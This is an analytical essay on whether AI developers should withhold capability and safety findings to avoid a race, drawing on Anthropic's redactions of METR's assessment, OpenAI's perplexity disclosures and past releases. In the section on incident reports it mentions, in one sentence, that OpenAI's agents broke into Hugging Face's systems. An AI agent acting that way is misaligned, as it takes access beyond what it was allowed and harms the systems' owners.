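# Withholding AI capability and safety information to avoid a race: what evidence is needed

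## The argument for withholding, step by step

AI developers sometimes withhold results about their systems' capabilities or safety, arguing that publication would help or provoke competitors. In November 2026, Anthropic redacted data on its progress from an outside assessment, while OpenAI published such data about itself. Both companies gave safety as a reason. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic said the redacted information "could accelerate other AI developers". OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, conceded in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the new figures show competitors where his company stands, but he considered the need for shared safety measures more important.

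Anthropic's decision rests at least partly on the race argument, the claim that a developer should withhold information because releasing it would make competitors develop AI faster or less carefully. Few people in the industry doubt that the rivalry exists. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. But the race argument also depends on showing that releasing a particular graph or paper would intensify the competition, and the existence of competition does not show that.

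### Where the argument comes from

The vocabulary for this argument comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. Its typology distinguishes specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, from general ideas that create a risk even without a detailed specification. It also includes the risk of merely drawing attention to something people already know.

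Bostrom applied the question to AI in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, a 2016 technical report that became an article in *Global Policy* in 2017. His central worry was that competitors trying to build superintelligent AI first may accept a higher risk to humanity's survival in order to go faster. He thought openness about safety measures and goals was plausibly beneficial, while openness about source code, science "and possibly capability" could tighten the competition around the time advanced AI arrives. He did not conclude that developers should keep quiet. The data in dispute in November 2026 were largely capability information, meaning facts about what a system can do, how fast systems are improving, or how a developer achieved this. Bostrom was least sure about the effect of openness in that category.

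### Five claims

The race argument is a chain, and it fails if any one of these claims fails:

1. Rivals learn something from the disclosure.
2. What they learn makes them faster.
3. Greater speed, or closer rivalry, makes developers less careful.
4. Less care raises the risk of harm.
5. Withholding the information prevents this at an acceptable cost.

The claim about learning is false if rivals already know the fact or could discover it by using a product on sale. New information can speed rivals up in two ways. Know-how lets them run fewer experiments by skipping approaches that do not work, while news about a competitor motivates them to spend more money, hire more people, or bring a launch forward.

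Withholding information to slow a race is an argument about safety, rather than just market share, only if racing makes developers less careful. Bostrom argues that it could, because competition may become so close that a developer cannot win while using any safety method that slows it down or reduces performance. Suppose a leading developer is six months ahead and a safety method would delay it by four. It can use the method and stay in front. If a publication saves its nearest rival three months, the lead shrinks to three, and using the method would put the leader behind. The same publication changes nothing for a leader who is a year ahead, who could still use the method and stay in front, or for one who is two months ahead, who would have fallen behind by using it anyway. Whether the months gained by withholding (how much later a rival reaches a given capability because it lacked the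 information) make a difference therefore depends on the size of the lead and how much the safety method would set the leader back.

Several writers have argued that developers would respond to such pressure by cutting corners. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), in *Racing to the precipice*, built a formal model in which each team has reason to skimp on precautions to finish first. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn of a race to the bottom on safety practices if the United States and China compete to build AI that matches the best humans at most cognitive tasks. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues (2023), in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, imagined twenty major developers, all within three months of the leader. In their scenario, the cautious developers cut back on safety to stay competitive, which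 lowers average caution and puts more pressure on everyone to cut further. These are arguments about how rivals would behave, not observations of how they have behaved.

The claim that less care means more harm is probably too obvious to need evidence when a system is powerful enough to escape its makers' control. It is less obvious when the skipped precaution never worked, or when the system is too weak to do much damage.

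The claim about what withholding prevents and its drawbacks contains several others. Rivals must not get the same information from a leak, a departing employee or their own experiments. Withholding also means that outside researchers who cannot see a result cannot find the flaws in it. And the developer that stays silent must be more careful than the ones it holds back, because protecting a careless developer's lead makes things worse. Wasil and colleagues say explicitly that their case for restraint relies on the leading developers being relatively responsible.

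The five claims together are less probable than any one of them. If each had an 80 percent chance of being true, given the truth of those before it, all five would hold about one time in three. A one-in-three chance of averting a catastrophe could still justify withholding a good deal of information. But showing that rivals would benefit from a document is not enough to justify withholding it. The developer also has to address care, harm and the drawbacks of withholding.

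Wasil and colleagues offer a reason for a developer to withhold information when in doubt. The developer can still publish the information later, but cannot recall it once it is published. This difference is real, but it matters less for information that loses its use with time, such as a warning about a system already in service, which is of little use a year late.

### Six kinds of information

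Whether the argument holds depends heavily on what the developer would disclose. There are at least three kinds of capability information: methods, proof that a capability is achievable, and facts about a developer's position in the race.

The claims about learning and speed are most plausible when the information is a method, because a rival can follow a method whatever its motives are. For example, the paper on the Chinchilla scaling laws showed how to divide a computing budget between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. Wasil and colleagues think the paper may have increased the number of organisations able to build powerful language models.

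An existence proof shows that something can be done without showing how. For example, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that OpenAI's models began consistently to resolve long-standing open problems in mathematics at a log-perplexity of around 0.76. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. A rival who reads this learns that the capability is possible and roughly what score to aim for, which might be enough to settle an internal debate about where to spend money, but it still has to reach that score by its own efforts. Existence proofs are hard to withhold for long, because a company that sells a system shows every customer what the system can do.

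A developer's position in the race is how far along it is compared with others. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes Microsoft's announcement that its own base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test, roughly level with the model underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anyone can now see the gap between the two companies. Nobody could build a model from that score, so it could speed up a rival only by motivating it, and it could also have the opposite effect. A developer just behind may hurry, but one far ahead may relax and one hopelessly behind may give up. To withhold facts about position on race grounds, a developer therefore needs evidence about how rivals react to news, which is harder to get than evidence that a recipe works.

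Safety information covers evaluation results, incident reports, risk assessments and methods for making systems safer, and the argument for withholding it tends to fail at a different step. A safety technique, such as a way to monitor the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, makes a rival that adopts it more careful, or at least makes it easier for the rival to be careful. In the invented example above, a technique that cut the delay from four months to two would let the leader stay cautious even after its lead had shrunk to three. The exception is a technique that also improves the product. A way to make models follow instructions more reliably, for example, is also a capability method, and the race argument can apply to that aspect of it.

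Findings of risk are more awkward because they can also reveal capability. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. That threshold concerns how much AI speeds up AI research, so a competitor may read the warning as a sign that Anthropic is pulling ahead. Publishing the verdict without the measurements behind it can often separate the warning from the news about capability, but outsiders must then take the verdict on trust.

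The race argument looks weakest for incident reports. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A competitor that reads about such an event mostly learns that its own agents might do the same. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives some indication of how the incident affected the company itself. The working weeks its researchers documented on safety and alignment rose by 77 percent between January and September, and growth picked up significantly after the company's response to the incident. A rival that only reads about an incident may do nothing in response, but it is hard to see why the account would make that rival less careful.

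Real documents mix these kinds of information. An assessment of how fast a developer is moving may contain the developer's position in the race, a method and a finding of risk. A developer that withholds the whole document to avoid a race therefore needs the argument to hold for every part of it, while one that redacts passages needs it to hold only for those passages.

### Who restricts the release

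In the most common case, a developer decides by itself not to publish. It can also withhold only in part. Wasil and colleagues point out that it can choose what to release, to whom and when, for instance by giving a result to vetted researchers months before the public sees it.

A developer can also use contracts to keep others silent. Employees sign confidentiality agreements, and evaluators accept conditions in exchange for access. METR agreed to let Anthropic redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, but kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Someone bound by a contract may disagree with the decision to withhold information, whereas a developer that chooses to withhold its own information rarely does.

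Competitors could agree to withhold information together. This would address the worry that one firm's restraint achieves nothing while others publish, but it would also look much like a cartel. When OpenAI published its figures, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he hoped the field could agree to common limits, in remarks that thezvi reproduces. He meant limits on development, which require companies to publish more so that each can check whether the others comply.

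Finally, a government can forbid publication. Free-speech law applies only in this case. In the United States, the First Amendment restrains the government but gives nobody a claim against a private company that chooses to say nothing, so no free-speech ruling decides whether Anthropic was entitled to redact METR's assessment.

The rulings are also useful because they show what happened when a party had to produce evidence for a similar argument. The US government once defended a ban on printing alcohol content on beer labels as a way to stop brewers from competing on strength, and judges had to ask whether such a race would really occur and whether the ban did anything to prevent it. Those questions closely match the race argument's claims about speed and prevention. Unlike the government in those cases, a private developer can act on its own answers without showing anyone the evidence.

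### Misuse and profit

Developers who withhold information often have two other grounds for doing so, and the race argument is easy to confuse with both.

Fear of misuse is a separate reason to withhold information. The concern there is that a criminal or hostile state will deliberately use an AI system to do harm, whereas the race argument is concerned with a competent competitor who has no bad intentions but hurries. A developer that fears only misuse could share the details of a new attack with rival developers, who also need to defend against it. One that fears only a race could not share its growth figures with rivals, but it could show them to a regulator or an auditor that builds no models.

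The other ground for withholding is profit. Disclosure that helps a rival costs the developer's owners money, even if the rival is more careful than they are. The two grounds are hard to separate in practice, because a developer usually has both reasons to withhold a fact that would help a competitor. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions on the grounds that the material was "commercially sensitive" and risked giving others a roadmap for going faster. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public. The concern about a race may have been sincere, but the redactions are not evidence of that, because a company that cared only about its share price would have had reason to make many of the same cuts.

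Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate whom thezvi quotes, argued that such figures cannot be very commercially sensitive, since OpenAI published its own, and that the public interest in Anthropic's equivalents outweighs whatever sensitivity remains. This has some force against withholding to protect profits, although a company may publish figures even when doing so does real harm to its business, and Pachocki indicated that the decision took some thought. It does not answer the case for withholding to avoid a race, because publishing a figure can do a company little commercial harm and still spur a competitor on.

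The commercial and race-avoidance grounds for withholding sometimes support different decisions, and those are the cases to examine. Wasil and colleagues note that commercial incentives often favour publication, because impressive findings attract investment and talented researchers. A developer that hides its methods but advertises what they achieved is therefore serving its commercial interests in both respects. Under the race argument, it should also think hard about the advertisement, which shows rivals that the results are achievable.

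## What AI developers have withheld, and the reasons they gave

### From GPT-2 to Google's publication rules

In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of plausible prose. It described the method in *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019) and released a much smaller version of the model, but did not release the training data or training code. OpenAI said it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. Its evidence was samples of the model's writing, which showed that a machine could produce such text but not that anyone would use it in these ways.

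OpenAI conceded that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give people time to discuss the consequences. It released larger versions in May and August, and by August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. When it released the full model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". That may mean the delay helped or that the danger was small to begin with. The staged release at least let OpenAI learn from how people used each version before it released a larger one.

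Anthropic came much closer to the race argument in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). It wrote that it generally does not publish capabilities work because it does not want to speed up AI progress. It also said that it had trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began offering Claude to customers only after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic was therefore worried that demonstrating what was possible, as well as publishing methods, could speed up progress.

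Anthropic published no evidence that an earlier launch would have hurried its rivals. Withholding Claude could not have delayed a race by much, because OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, six to eight months after Anthropic had trained Claude. Anthropic's caution about demonstrations did not last. In March 2024 it launched Claude 3 Opus with a table of benchmark scores higher than those of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best-known model. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's data include a withheld model from 2022, codenamed "Unreleased 2022", which may or may not be the early Claude.

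When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected safety to matter more as models grew stronger.

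According to the system card, the safety document that accompanied the report, OpenAI asked expert forecasters how different ways of launching GPT-4 would affect the pace of competition. They predicted that waiting another six months and launching with less publicity would slow it down. OpenAI added that a quiet launch may achieve little when the public can try an impressive new capability for itself. This is a rare example of a developer seeking evidence for the race argument and reporting what it found. But the forecasts concerned the launch's timing and publicity, not the technical details that OpenAI withheld. The forecasters might have predicted a larger or smaller effect from withholding those details.

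Google tightened its rules on publishing research in the same period, reportedly for commercial reasons. The Washington Post reported in May 2023 that Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, had told staff in February that they could share their papers only after Google had turned the work into products. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was waiting six months before publishing generative AI papers that it considered strategic. Researchers also told the newspaper that DeepMind had blocked a paper that compared Google's Gemini model unfavourably with GPT-4. DeepMind said that its updated policies still allowed its teams to publish.

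Google's conduct shows that an AI developer may keep its methods secret for business reasons alone, so secrecy at Anthropic or OpenAI is very weak evidence that either company fears a race.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic's redactions of November 2026 are easier to examine than these earlier decisions, because outsiders saw the material before the company removed it. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their number at the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

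Anthropic showed them a great deal. In the summary that thezvi reproduces, the data include:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models
- records of how efficiently Anthropic trains and runs its models, and how this has changed
- the computing power used for training
- the number of staff, and which of them had contributed to particular advances
- spending on AI agents, and the amount of code that teams produced
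- internal surveys and documents on how much AI was helping

METR also interviewed about fifteen employees, but Anthropic still withheld some information from it. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases the company declined to provide relevant information.

METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very unsure of this figure and would not have been surprised by one closer to 1.3 or 3 times. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR's team also had some disagreements about the evidence.

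Much of the public support for the estimate comes from an index that combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. On this index, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic's document for its Haiku 5.5 model had given 1.7, and Infobae explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic has not released. Bot Mutiny reports that other ways of doing the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. The index may also exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks whose answers are easy to check.

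METR attributed most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent, to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It gave little weight to employees' reports of their own productivity. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model reported being about twelve times as productive on average, but they had put little effort into their answers, and speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company to the same degree.

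To understand why METR settled on a figure near 2 rather than 1.4, an outsider would need to see the rest of its evidence. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, but let METR state its main conclusions. In response, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR says this table and its notes in the text cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. It found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

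thezvi notes that the removed material includes the analysis of bottlenecks, meaning shortages of computing power, data or ideas that could stop progress from accelerating further. Anthropic also removed the detailed description of the data that METR had seen, and KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that the redactions limited how METR could present more detailed estimates of the acceleration. The redactions were much more extensive than in an earlier review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its Opus 4.6 model. In March, METR (2026) listed five passages that it had read and that the public version of that report left out.

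Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, he said he did not want to hand others a roadmap of "exactly what is driving the speedup", and he thought revealing it would worsen the risks that worried METR. He called this a tradeoff and said Anthropic was still weighing it. The statement does not include an estimate of how much time a rival would save with the roadmap.

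McCandlish's reason is strongest for information about methods. A competitor that knew which changes had made Anthropic's training more efficient could have its own researchers pursue the same ones. The reason is weaker for the analysis of bottlenecks, because Anthropic let METR publish its conclusion that it saw no evidence of significant limits in algorithms, computing power or data over the next twelve months, though METR was not confident about this. A rival considering whether to invest in automated research therefore already knows that the investment seems worthwhile and that there is no obvious obstacle. To justify the redactions on race grounds, Anthropic would have to show how much more the details would help a rival that already knows the conclusions.

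One omission from an earlier document, the risk report Anthropic issued in August, is harder to explain as the removal of a roadmap. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

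The public version left out information about Anthropic's position, not its methods. Its wording made the acceleration look smaller and more certain than it was, and KSL quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Less than three months later, Anthropic allowed METR to publish an estimate of about 2. Anthropic might say that a higher figure in the original report would have alarmed its competitors into hurrying, but either that was not the reason or it had since changed its mind about the danger.

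### OpenAI's perplexity figures

On 22 November, just over two weeks after METR's report, OpenAI published training figures that developers usually keep secret. Pachocki gave the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models, which have been trained to predict text but have not had the further training that turns them into products. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Recent models score below 0.8, a range OpenAI links to major new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. Pachocki expects more such abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be.

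He wanted developers to use such figures to agree not to train models beyond a certain point until they had reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring what AI systems do. Companies would need to know where the others stand to make such an agreement. The figures would help because they show this, but for the same reason they might also provoke a rival. Pachocki put the benefit above the competitive drawback, but neither he nor McCandlish tried to measure either one.

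Outsiders can learn less from a score of this kind than it seems. Pachocki himself listed several weaknesses, according to Mint's *Explained*. Developers train and test on different data, and the score does not correspond to any particular task. It also leaves out what a model gains from reasoning step by step before it answers, and nobody knows how low it can go. OpenAI measures it on a fixed sample of its own code, which most outsiders do not have. thezvi reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact of measurement, though thezvi doubts it.

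Microsoft could make a direct comparison because it had access to OpenAI's test data and used the same tokenizer, the component that splits text into the units a model predicts. It published its score of 0.819 with OpenAI's permission. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, supported the disclosure as a step towards coordination but called the access to OpenAI's data a special case. Other companies would need a shared test set and probably a different unit of measurement. Microsoft's reply shows that a second company was willing to reveal its position, but not whether a company without such ties to OpenAI would do the same.

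OpenAI may also have had less public-spirited motives. Xataka's *OpenAI le ha puesto un número a la inteligencia de sus modelos* suggests that the company wanted to stay in the news and set the standard its competitors would have to follow. These motives are compatible with a sincere concern for safety, but they mean that publishing information is no better proof of a developer's good intentions than withholding it.

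### Whether OpenAI's disclosure undermines Anthropic's redactions

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thanked OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had. Nathan Calvin, who argued that such figures cannot be very sensitive, suspects that the unredacted METR report contains the same kind of scores for Anthropic's models, but he stresses in a post quoted by thezvi that he has no private information about this.

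If he is right, OpenAI's example is a good reason for Anthropic to release those scores, or at least to explain why releasing them would do more damage than OpenAI's release did. It is a poor reason to release everything else METR saw, because OpenAI published a series of results without a breakdown of the improvements that produced them, and that breakdown is what McCandlish said he wanted to protect. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, a footnote in OpenAI's post attributes the rapid improvement of 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation. That explanation is too general to show other developers how to reproduce the improvement.

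The comparison is also unfair to Anthropic in another way. Anthropic let an outside organisation examine its private records for eleven weeks and publish a verdict that Anthropic did not control, while OpenAI's post reported the company's own measurements of its own data. A count of published figures would miss that each company revealed something the other had not.

A rival can combine a harmless-looking score with public test results to learn something about how a developer works. thezvi observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores on OpenAI's graph, although almost three years separate them. He infers that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from the later stages of training, and that the initial stage began to improve again with GPT-5.3. A competitor could draw the same inference and learn roughly which stages of training had produced OpenAI's gains. The hint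 is crude, and much of it was probably known in the industry already, but Anthropic could fairly raise the same concern about its own scores.

### Telling the motives apart

Outsiders cannot observe a company's motives, but they can ask what it would have done if it had only one of them. The most informative clue is how much the company gave up by withholding. In 2022 Anthropic gave up the chance to launch a popular chatbot before OpenAI did. A company interested only in revenue would have had little reason to do that, unless the model was not yet good enough to sell. Keeping training methods secret is weak evidence of concern about a race, because the developer gives up much less and also protects its business.

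It is also useful to check whether the secrecy ends when the stated reason no longer applies. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 after watching for misuse and finding little. Competition does not easily explain how long the company stayed silent about GPT-4. By March 2025, two years after GPT-4's release, OpenAI had still not published the model's size, although several companies had released models at least as capable and a rival had little to gain from the number. Habit or a wish not to set a precedent may be part of the explanation. Disclosing the training data also risked helping people who were suing the company over copyright.

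A third clue is whether the withheld information is embarrassing. If the Financial Times' sources are right, DeepMind stopped a paper that showed a Google product in a bad light, and fear of a race does not explain that decision. Anthropic's August report raises a similar suspicion, since the missing passage made the company's own risk look more serious. But Anthropic later allowed METR to say that the public version had understated the acceleration, when it could have used its redaction rights to protect its image.

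The headline result of METR's assessment does not help to separate the race argument from commercial motives. Anthropic disclosed that its progress had doubled but withheld the causes. This suited the coming share sale as well as the race argument, because investors like to hear of rapid progress and of secrets that competitors do not have. In a document for investors, quoted by thezvi, Anthropic also wrote that its public call to slow down AI "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". This caveat suggests that the redactions were meant to slow other developers and not Anthropic, though it is no reason to think McCandlish insincere about the roadmap. The race argument then depends on Anthropic being more careful than the other developers.

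Securities law could explain some of the silence, even if concern about rivals played no part. thezvi points out that Anthropic, newly listed on the stock market, was in a quiet period until 14 December, when a company limits its public statements so that investors rely on the official offering documents. He also mentions Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which lets buyers of the shares sue if those documents contained a material error or left out a material fact that they had to include. If Anthropic published a striking new figure days after selling shares, a lawyer would ask why investors had not seen it earlier. METR's data also included forecasts for a future model. Forecasts are particularly risky because the protection US law gives to companies' forward-looking statements does not cover those made in connection with an initial public offering.

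This explanation fits Anthropic's failure to match OpenAI's figures in late November better than it fits the redactions. Anthropic was already preparing its share sale when METR published on 5 November, so its lawyers may have influenced the redactions. But the company told METR that it was removing information that could speed up other developers, and it allowed an estimate of its overall progress, which would probably interest investors more than any training curve. Microsoft's example does not settle the question, because its shares have traded for decades and a company that has just sold shares for the first time faces different constraints.

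The legal explanation can be tested once the quiet period ends. If Anthropic publishes comparable scores soon after 14 December, the quiet period was probably why it had withheld them. If it does not, the commercial and race-avoidance reasons become more likely. On 5 November, McCandlish also promised a report within weeks on the speed of progress inside Anthropic and on where the company stands against its own safety policy. Even if the report contains no training scores, Anthropic could use it to say which of the redacted facts it considers dangerous in a rival's hands and which it withheld for other reasons.

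## How much disclosure speeds up rivals

It is hard to estimate how much time a roadmap like Anthropic's would save a rival, partly because a disclosure can help in several ways. It can supply a method to copy, show that a goal is reachable, point to a better research direction, or attract money and staff.

### What each channel would look like in data

If rivals copy a published method, their systems are likely to share details with it that could easily have been different, such as the exact training settings. The rivals are also likely to use less computing power than the first developer did. Most of the benefit should go to organisations that already have the hardware and staff to use the method.

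Announcing that a capability has been achieved, even without revealing the method, spares rivals the risk of spending a year on something impossible. Evidence of this effect would be several organisations starting similar projects with different designs soon after such an announcement. Researchers might also say in interviews that they had proposed such a project earlier but failed to get funding.

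A hint about which direction to pursue helps rivals more than proof that something can be done, but less than a recipe for doing it. In a paper on government AI safety institutes (AISIs), *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs?*, Thurnherr (2025) argues that leaked evaluation results could guide competitors towards research they would not otherwise have thought promising. The argument is not supported by data. If it is right, researchers should switch topics after a disclosure even when their total spending stays the same. News that an approach failed could also redirect rivals, by letting them drop it.

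If an impressive result attracts money and staff, spending and hiring should rise after it is announced, even at organisations that used none of its technical ideas. This channel is probably the hardest to measure, because investors react to many things at once and data centres take a long time to build.

### Calculating the months gained

The time gained by withholding information is how much later a rival reaches a capability than it would have if the developer had published. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival would need 5 months to copy a published method and 9 months to rediscover it alone. Withholding the method gains 4 months rather than 9, because copying it would also have taken time.

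The example can also include a 50 percent chance that someone leaks the method at month 3. The rival still takes its usual 5 months to copy the method, so after a leak it finishes at month 8.

| Invented example | Rival arrives if the method is secret | Rival arrives if the method is public | Months gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leak | Month 9 | Month 5 | 4 |
| Leak at month 3 | Month 8 | Month 5 | 3 |
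| Average, with a 50% chance of a leak | Month 8.5 | Month 5 | 3.5 |

The leak reduces the developer's gain by only half a month on average, because it comes late compared with the 4 months at stake. A leak in the first week would eliminate nearly all of the gain. A leak after month 4 would change nothing, since the rival would finish its own version before it could finish copying. If rediscovery takes R months, copying takes C months and the leak comes at month L, the gain is the smaller of R − C and L.

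The example may overstate the time gained by secrecy, because a rival with three months of its own work behind it would probably copy faster than one starting from nothing. If it needed only three more months after the leak, it would finish at month 6, and withholding would have gained one month.

The average can also mislead, because a leader that needs all 4 months to apply a safety method has them in only half of cases. The developer also has to choose which rival to base the calculation on, since a university group might take years to rediscover something that the nearest competitor is already testing.

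In any real case, the developer either published or did not, so researchers can observe only one date when a rival caught up. They have to estimate when the rival would have caught up had the developer made the other choice.

### How models like GPT-3 spread

In May 2020, OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. Two years later, for Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier used public sources and exchanges with about thirty experts to trace how GPT-3 and eight similar models had spread.

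DeepMind had trained a better model, Gopher, by December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. It did not publish Gopher until December 2021, so the delay would have looked like nineteen months to anyone going by its announcements. Meta's OPT-175B, which appeared in May 2022, was the first successful explicit attempt to replicate GPT-3. Cottier puts its release 23 months after the original.

Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power they needed. According to Cottier, they had not appreciated how useful large language models were, or how predictably the models improved as they grew, until they saw GPT-3. He doubts that anything else OpenAI published about GPT-3 had much effect on them. Organisations further from the frontier lacked mainly computing power and, to a lesser extent, expertise. Across his cases, Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3's capabilities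 as the factor that sped up development most, followed by sponsorship of computing power and then the release of free software tools.

Published technical details saved a modest amount of time. EleutherAI, an independent research collective that was also trying to replicate GPT-3, took its training settings from OpenAI's paper. Cottier estimates that this shortened the project by one month (90 percent confidence interval zero to three months). He thinks the lack of published training code delayed EleutherAI by two months and Meta by only two weeks, probably because Meta had more resources and talent. Publishing all the settings of a model like GPT-3 saves about 8 percent of the computing cost of replicating it.

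Some published methods help rivals far more than that. He estimates that following the Chinchilla scaling laws cuts the computing cost of training a model equivalent to GPT-3 by a factor of about three. A developer that withholds everything technical is therefore protecting a few valuable ideas along with many details that would save a rival a week or two.

Cottier also estimated how long rivals would have taken without the GPT-3 paper and OpenAI's earlier paper on scaling laws, which describe how models improve with scale. He thinks it would have taken six months for anyone else to either build a model with GPT-3's capabilities or discover the scaling laws (90 percent confidence interval 1 to 18 months). The time gained by secrecy depends on which they would have done. If a rival had only discovered the scaling laws by then, it would still have had to build a model, so secrecy might have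 gained around six months. If it had already built the model, secrecy would have gained nothing, because DeepMind took seven months even with the papers.

Cottier estimates that OpenAI delayed the GPT-3 paper by four months and DeepMind delayed the Gopher paper by nine, partly to postpone wide access to a powerful model. He believes both delays significantly slowed the spread of such models, but he did not estimate by how much.

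He acknowledges that many of his estimates span an order of magnitude, that the cases all come from one narrow field, and that many of his conclusions rest more on argument and intuition than on hard evidence. The study is also dated, because leading developers in 2026 already know that larger models are useful and would learn less from an announcement like GPT-3's. Its lesson about persuasion still applies when somebody shows that a new kind of system works.

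### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) disclosed that o1 had been trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, to improve its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). Two charts showed its accuracy on the AIME, a hard mathematics exam for high-school students, rising steadily with more training and with more time to think. On the 2024 exams, o1 solved 74 percent of the problems at the first attempt, while GPT-4o, OpenAI's previous model, solved 12 percent.

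The post left out the algorithm, the training data and the size of the model. It included a few complete examples of o1's reasoning, but users saw only summaries. OpenAI gave several reasons for hiding the rest, including user experience, "competitive advantage" and the wish to monitor the model's unaltered reasoning. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the programmer Simon Willison, who disliked the decision, took the competitive reason to mean that OpenAI did not want others to train their models on o1's reasoning. A rival therefore had no instructions for reproducing o1, but did know that the goal was reachable, roughly which kind of training had reached it, and that more computing power kept helping.

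The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis based on the WeirdML benchmark, describes R1 as the first really capable open reasoning model and puts it four months after o1-preview, although R1 did not fully catch up. Four months may overstate the delay, because DeepSeek had previewed the model in November.

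To the extent that R1 matched o1, withholding the method delayed DeepSeek by four months at most. DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI announced o1, without having OpenAI's method. If OpenAI had published the method with the announcement, it could not have helped DeepSeek before that day. The delay was probably shorter than four months, since DeepSeek would have needed time to train a model even with the method. Withholding the announcement as well might have delayed DeepSeek longer, but OpenAI would have had to keep o1 off the market.

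It is much harder to judge how far the announcement helped DeepSeek, because there are several other plausible explanations for its speed:

- DeepSeek may have been on the way already. In February 2024, seven months before o1, it had described a reinforcement learning method for mathematical reasoning, which it later used for R1.
- Information had leaked. Reuters reported in July 2024 that OpenAI was working on a reasoning project with the codename Strawberry.
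- DeepSeek may have trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. In January 2025 OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen evidence of this. Hiding o1's full reasoning would have made such copying less useful without preventing it.

An outsider would need DeepSeek's internal records to tell these explanations apart. If the company moved staff and computing power to the project in the weeks after 12 September, the announcement probably mattered. If the project was already at full size in August, the announcement can have done little more than confirm that DeepSeek was right.

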